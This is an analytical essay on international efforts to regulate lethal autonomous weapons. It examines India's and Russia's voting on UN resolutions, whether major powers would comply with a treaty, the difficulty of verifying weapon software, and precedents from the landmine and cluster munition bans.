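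These pressures are real, but they do not show that India needs weapons that choose their own targets. As examples of autonomous systems that Indian industry already makes, the Carnegie Endowment cites a countermeasure dispenser and a device for towing artillery. Its maritime example is an MQ-9B SeaGuardian, a remotely piloted aircraft that India sent to a hijacked ship. None of the three would meet India's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and the proposals in Geneva would not stop anyone from watching a border with drones. India's military interest is mostly in remaining free to develop or buy fully autonomous weapons later.

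Industry is part of India's case. According to Trisha Ray, India's state defence research organisation was developing the Ghatak, an uncrewed aircraft, while officers complained that the organisation's projects were often outdated by the time they arrived. The government hoped start-ups would be faster, but Ray argues that heavy regulation would hold them back. In a 2019 interview with Ray, after leaving the chair, Gill said India was also thinking of "the economic transformation opportunities" in the same technologies.

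Indian public opinion put little pressure on the government to change course. In a 2019 Ipsos online poll that Ray cites, 50 per cent of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, the highest share of any country surveyed, and 37 per cent opposed them.

### Four resolutions

Austria has put forward resolutions on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly since 2023. The First Committee votes first, usually about a month before the full Assembly. The totals below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

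| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | No | No |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | No |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Yes, in the First Committee | Presumably no |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | No total available | Did not vote no | No, in the First Committee |

India voted no in the Assembly in 2023, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch. In December 2024 it was one of fifteen countries that abstained, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre, alongside China and Israel but also Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states.

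Russia probably voted no in 2025, but this is inferred partly from its no votes in the years before and after. The catalogue entry for the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists Russia as an additional sponsor, almost certainly by mistake. Russia was one of three governments that asked for votes on the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), which sponsors do not normally do.

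The 2023 resolution made few demands. It stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons and sought governments' views, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment thinks India voted against the resolution because it took the subject outside the CCW.

The next year's text went further in the direction India disliked by calling for informal talks in New York in 2025 (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). Yet India moved from voting no to abstaining. In its explanation of vote, India (2024) said it had abstained on two operative paragraphs because parallel processes duplicate "efforts and resources". It did not explain why it no longer opposed the resolution as a whole.

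India also voted against two paragraphs of the preamble in 2024. One concerned international human rights law and international criminal law, which India considered outside the committee's remit. In the other, India objected to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". The totals in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) show a single vote against each paragraph, so no other country, including Russia, joined India in voting against them.

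In 2025 the sponsors dropped the New York talks, which about 96 states had attended in May. The new resolution only encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying a place or format. It backed the expert group's existing mandate and asked the CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign was disappointed and called the text "a modest approach". India voted yes and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns", but abstained on one paragraph, about human rights law.

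India's position had changed less than its vote. It still called the CCW the appropriate forum and noted that the expert group's mandate did not prejudge what kind of instrument would result. Its view on human rights law had not changed, although its vote had softened. In a separate explanation that month, on a resolution about military AI, India (2025) rejected "obligations arising out of international human rights law" in armed conflict. Human rights law generally permits lethal force in fewer circumstances than the law of war does, which may matter to a government facing insurgencies at home.

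The concessions in the text therefore explain most of India's move from abstention to yes, but not its earlier move from no to abstention, when the sponsors were asking for more. India also compromised somewhat in 2025, when it voted for a resolution that mentions future negotiation, six months after supporting a narrow prohibition in its working paper. It did not vote for a treaty, since the instrument could still be non-binding. The United States moved in the opposite direction, voting for the 2023 resolution but becoming one of the five opponents in October 2026.

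### India and the decisions of 2026

The October 2026 resolution kept the subject in the CCW and left the legal status of the instrument open, as India wanted, but it was firmer about timing and asked for negotiations now. Løvold reported that Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. Published accounts do not make clear whether India voted yes or abstained. A yes would mean that India thought enough of the preparatory work was done, while an abstention would suggest that it still did not.

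There is also no available record of what India said about a binding protocol at the expert group's September session or the November Review Conference. Both meetings decided by consensus, so India did not block the September report or the November mandate. Løvold's account of the last night does not mention India. This is only weak evidence that India would have accepted a protocol, because a government with doubts can stay silent while others object.

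The mandate suits India because it keeps the work in the CCW and allows the politically binding text that India said in 2024 it could support.

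## Does their opposition show that major powers would never comply?

Russia's use of the veto makes it easy to doubt that a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve anything. The doubters' argument goes roughly like this:

1. The major military powers reject binding rules.
2. If other states made a treaty anyway, those powers would stay out of it, or join and cheat.
3. Autonomy is mostly software, so nobody could catch the cheats.
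4. The treaty would therefore bind only the scrupulous, and leave them weaker.

The best-known version of this argument appeared in March 2021 in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up to advise it. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued against a global ban because states had no agreed definition, nobody could verify compliance, and commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". The commission expected a ban mainly to pressure countries that obey international law, including the United States and its allies.

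The commission based this conclusion on Russian and Chinese weapons and policies, not on Russia's behaviour in Geneva. It pointed out that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, that a Chinese company was advertising a drone capable of autonomous lethal strikes, and that neither government had published rules like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Its case against a treaty does not mention India. Its complaint about definitions is also weaker now that the expert group has adopted a definition.

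More recent versions of this argument focus less on Russia's character and more on the danger of one-sided restraint. Mathis (2026), in *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’*, cites a France 24 report that, with a possible war against China in mind, American officials do not want to limit their ability to fight. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes a fear of limits that "a less conscientious enemy" could exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same argument about large-scale AI development, where states may refuse limits if they cannot trust others to keep them.

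India appears in the debate mostly on lists of obstructive states, often drawn up by people who want a treaty. In May 2025 Human Rights Watch named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as military powers that had exploited the consensus rule. According to Dawn, Amnesty International grouped India with the United States, Russia and China as preferring national guidelines or existing law. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a newsletter article, lists six obstructing countries, including Russia and India, and says none of them wants binding obligations on systems it is developing. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what these governments would do once a treaty existed.

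### Staying out and cheating

A government can block treaty talks, decline to join, join and comply, or join and cheat. People who argue that major powers would never comply treat the first two as evidence that these governments would cheat, so it helps to look at what Russia and India have done about other weapons.

| Treaty | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Joined in 1999; no established violation | Joined in 1999; no established violation |
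| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Joined in 1997; destroyed its declared stockpile by 2017; accused of using chemical weapons since, which it denies | Joined in 1996; destroyed its declared stockpile by 2009 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Never joined; has used mines extensively in Ukraine | Never joined; mined its border with Pakistan in 2001–02 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Never joined; has used them extensively in Ukraine | Never joined |
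| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Destroyed its missiles by 1991; accused of a violation from 2014, which it denied | Not a party, as the treaty was between Washington and Moscow |

Russia's record gives doubters considerable evidence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of nearly 40,000 tonnes of Russian chemical agents. But after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent, and in 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. The OPCW has confirmed the nerve agent in the Salisbury case and a riot-control agent in samples from the Ukrainian front, without saying who used them. NATO also endorsed the American finding that Russia had built a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew from the treaty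 in August 2019.

The closest parallel to what the doubters fear is the Soviet Union's violation of the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The Soviet government joined the treaty, which has no inspectors, but secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years afterwards. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

India, by contrast, declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent after joining the convention and destroyed it under inspection, although it had previously denied in public that it had chemical weapons. But the convention has an unusually strong inspection system, so India's compliance is weaker evidence of how it would treat a promise that nobody could check.

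Russia and India both stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Their absence leaves civilians exposed to these weapons, but it does not violate the treaties, which bind only the states that join them. This record suggests that either government would most likely stay out of a treaty it disliked rather than join and violate it.

### Checking software

A software update could let a drone that now needs a pilot choose its own targets, without changing how the drone looks. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that foreign inspectors would need short-notice access to a weapon's code to detect such a change. Few governments would agree to that access, since the code could show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

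Inspectors had an easier task with nuclear missiles than they would with AI. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no equivalent test for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks are doing internally, but their methods do not yet give results that experts everywhere would accept.

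Better technology would not entirely solve this. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to reassure a rival also reveals things the rival could use in a war. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley is writing about limits on training advanced AI, where inspectors could at least look for data centres, which are far more conspicuous than a small drone's targeting software.

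Still, many weapons treaties work without inspectors. The blinding laser protocol has no inspection system, and the mine and cluster munition bans rely mostly on members' own reports and evidence from the field. Mines leave fragments and casualties that journalists and deminers can document. Autonomous weapons would leave less evidence, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person approved the target. Investigators might need the weapon's data logs, which its owner would usually control.

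Some rules would be easier to check than others. If a treaty allowed autonomous weapons to attack only military objects, for example, repeated strikes on people by a model known to work without an operator would be suspicious, whatever its code contained. Outsiders could also ask to see test results. These checks would not expose a careful cheat, but they could make large-scale cheating harder.

The commission itself wanted Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, though it accepted that nobody could verify such pledges. It thought they could still be stabilising, because each country would have less reason to build a risky launch system if it believed the others had not. That reasoning applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because an army might gain quite a lot from secretly letting its drones pick targets, whereas no government gains from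 an accidental nuclear war.

NSCAI also recommended research into ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details, and it left open the possibility of rules on specific types of weapon once states could verify compliance. Its position in 2021 was therefore closer to postponing such rules than to rejecting them permanently.

### What a refusal to negotiate suggests

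Russia's resistance to the word "negotiate" in November 2026 suggests that it thought a treaty might constrain or embarrass it. If it had expected to cheat freely, it would have had little reason to object, because it could have joined the eventual treaty, taken credit for doing so and ignored it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. However, other motives could also explain Russia's resistance.

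Some further evidence suggests that wording mattered. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or water down provisions at the expert group's September session. A person familiar with the talks described this to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The text had no legal force, so the two governments presumably expected it to influence either a later treaty or how others judged their weapons.

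Russia may want to block a treaty rather than stay out of it because a treaty could affect Russia even if it never joined, though this is again an inference. Critics could stigmatize Russia for failing to meet the treaty's standard. Countries that buy Russian weapons or supply parts for them might adopt the rules. If enough states followed the rules out of a sense of legal duty, the rules could also become customary law, which can bind non-members.

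Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, suggests a motive that has little to do with compliance. She writes that Russia's main concerns are its equal right to take part in the debate and the promotion of a multipolar world, both of which she treats as signs of great-power identity. She also says that Russia opposes non-binding rules as well as binding ones, whereas Løvold expected Russia to push for voluntary measures in November. If Creutz is right about this, a plan to break a treaty cannot be the whole explanation for Russia's opposition, because non-binding rules create no legal duty to break.

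It is also possible that Russia would violate a treaty but still prefers to block one. Under the consensus rule, a country that blocks a treaty faces only some bad publicity, while a government caught violating one may face sanctions. Russia's diplomacy is therefore fairly clear evidence that it does not want a treaty, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave under one. Its record with chemical weapons and missiles is a better guide to that, and gives reason to doubt that it would comply.

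### Bans made without the major powers

After CCW talks failed to produce a ban on landmines or cluster munitions, Canada led talks outside the CCW on the Mine Ban Treaty, and Norway later did the same for the cluster munitions convention. Russia, India, China and the United States have joined neither treaty. More than 160 states belong to the mine ban and more than 110 to the cluster munitions ban.

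Supporters credit the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions with changing how some non-members behave. Trade in antipersonnel mines has shrunk to very little. In 2014 the United States limited its own use of these mines to the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, and said the political environment had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused, since the United States had already stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992.

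The restraint also proved fragile. The first Trump administration lifted the limit on mines in 2020. The Biden administration restored it in 2022, but then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Russia has shown no comparable restraint.

Then in 2025 members began to leave the mine ban. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing, saying that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom of choice. Finland announced on 1 April that it would prepare to leave, also because of Russia. The three Baltic states notified the United Nations on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March.

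These withdrawals are good evidence for the last step of the doubters' argument. Five law-abiding states had given up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept and used, and they decided that doing without it had become too dangerous. Creutz thinks similar worries probably explain why the Baltic states, Poland and Romania have abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. A treaty on those weapons could face the same problem, perhaps sooner, because drones matter more in the war in Ukraine than antipersonnel mines did in most armies' plans in 1997.

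But the five states left openly, under the treaty's own withdrawal clause, after complying for more than a decade. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. The treaty still binds more than 160 countries, and in many of them mines were more dangerous to farmers than to any invader. So a ban without the major powers can do good in most of the world and still fail the countries that border one of them.

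The blinding laser protocol is the more hopeful precedent, because Russia, India, China and the United States all joined it, and governments agreed on it before the weapons were in wide use. But armies gave up very little, since they could still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, and weapons that only blind people were never central to anyone's plans. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful for nearly everything a drone does, particularly when the enemy is jamming its radio link.

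### The opponents are no longer who they were

In 2021 the commission imagined a treaty that would constrain the United States while Russia and China ignored it. Since then the United States has become one of the treaty's main opponents, and it increasingly votes with Russia. It voted for a separate General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against it the next time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no.

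This supports the prediction that major powers would stay out. A treaty without the United States and Israel, as well as Russia, would leave out much of the industry that builds these weapons. Creutz mentions that in February 2026 the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic after the firm refused to let the military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A government that will not accept such a limit from a supplier is unlikely to accept one in a treaty soon.

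The same change weakens the link between opposing a treaty and planning to cheat. NSCAI opposed a ban while insisting that the United States would keep obeying humanitarian law, and said it worried that other countries would not comply. If the United States can sincerely refuse for that reason, so could Russia or India. Outsiders cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a government plans to cheat or fears that others will.

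China fits the argument even less well. According to Creutz, it has said that it could support a binding treaty when "conditions are mature" and accepts the two-tier approach in principle, while continuing to develop autonomous weapons. In November 2026 China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, according to the Guardian report summarised by Bot Mutiny. That position may require little of China, whose 2022 working paper described "unacceptable" weapons so narrowly that hardly any army would want one. One of its criteria was that nobody could switch the weapon off once launched. China could comply fully with a treaty that used that definition and give up almost nothing.

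India's shift at the General Assembly is modest, but it shows that a large military power's position can change with the wording of a proposal and the forum. It is now fair to say that Russia, the United States and Israel reject binding rules, but that description is too simple for India and China.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty have begun to look for ways around the veto. The Express Tribune reported after the November conference that some observers and former military officials wanted states to consider a new process outside the UN framework. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called for action "both within and beyond" the CCW.

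Governments might also be able to negotiate a treaty inside the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 any party can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agree (at least 65 of the 128), the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference to negotiate it. The 66 parties that say they are ready to negotiate would be just enough, but some of them may not want to override Russia. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single country might still be able to block the protocol at the end.

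Going outside the CCW would avoid that problem and could also be quick. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Stop Killer Robots argues that the states that still value international law should go ahead even if others refuse. Creutz notes that West African states are already pushing for a regional treaty banning autonomous weapons, and that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states have committed to supporting a treaty.

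The main objection to negotiating a treaty in another forum is that its members would mostly be countries that do not build the weapons. Creutz warns that the move could duplicate work and further alienate the most advanced military powers, whose participation matters most. India already objects to parallel sets of rules, so it might reject a treaty made elsewhere, even though its opposition had been slowly softening.

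Countries other than Russia and the United States might also stay out of a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also resisted a binding new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Creutz counts France and Germany among the countries pushing hard for regulation. Both accounts can be true if the two countries want rules but would accept voluntary ones.

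In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard doubts that states have to choose between a treaty and nothing. Some policymakers see a declaration, or guidance on existing law, as a step towards binding rules, because either can influence behaviour and build a shared understanding. Others fear that a modest agreement would end the chance of a stronger one. Both outcomes are possible, and the CCW's new mandate gives the cautious states a reason to wait.

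NATO governments would have a more practical worry about joining a ban without the United States. NSCAI warned that this would make it harder for American and allied forces to fight together. The cluster munitions convention dealt with the same problem by expressly allowing its members to take part in joint operations with non-members that use the weapons. Campaigners disliked the clause, but it let many NATO countries join while the United States stayed out.
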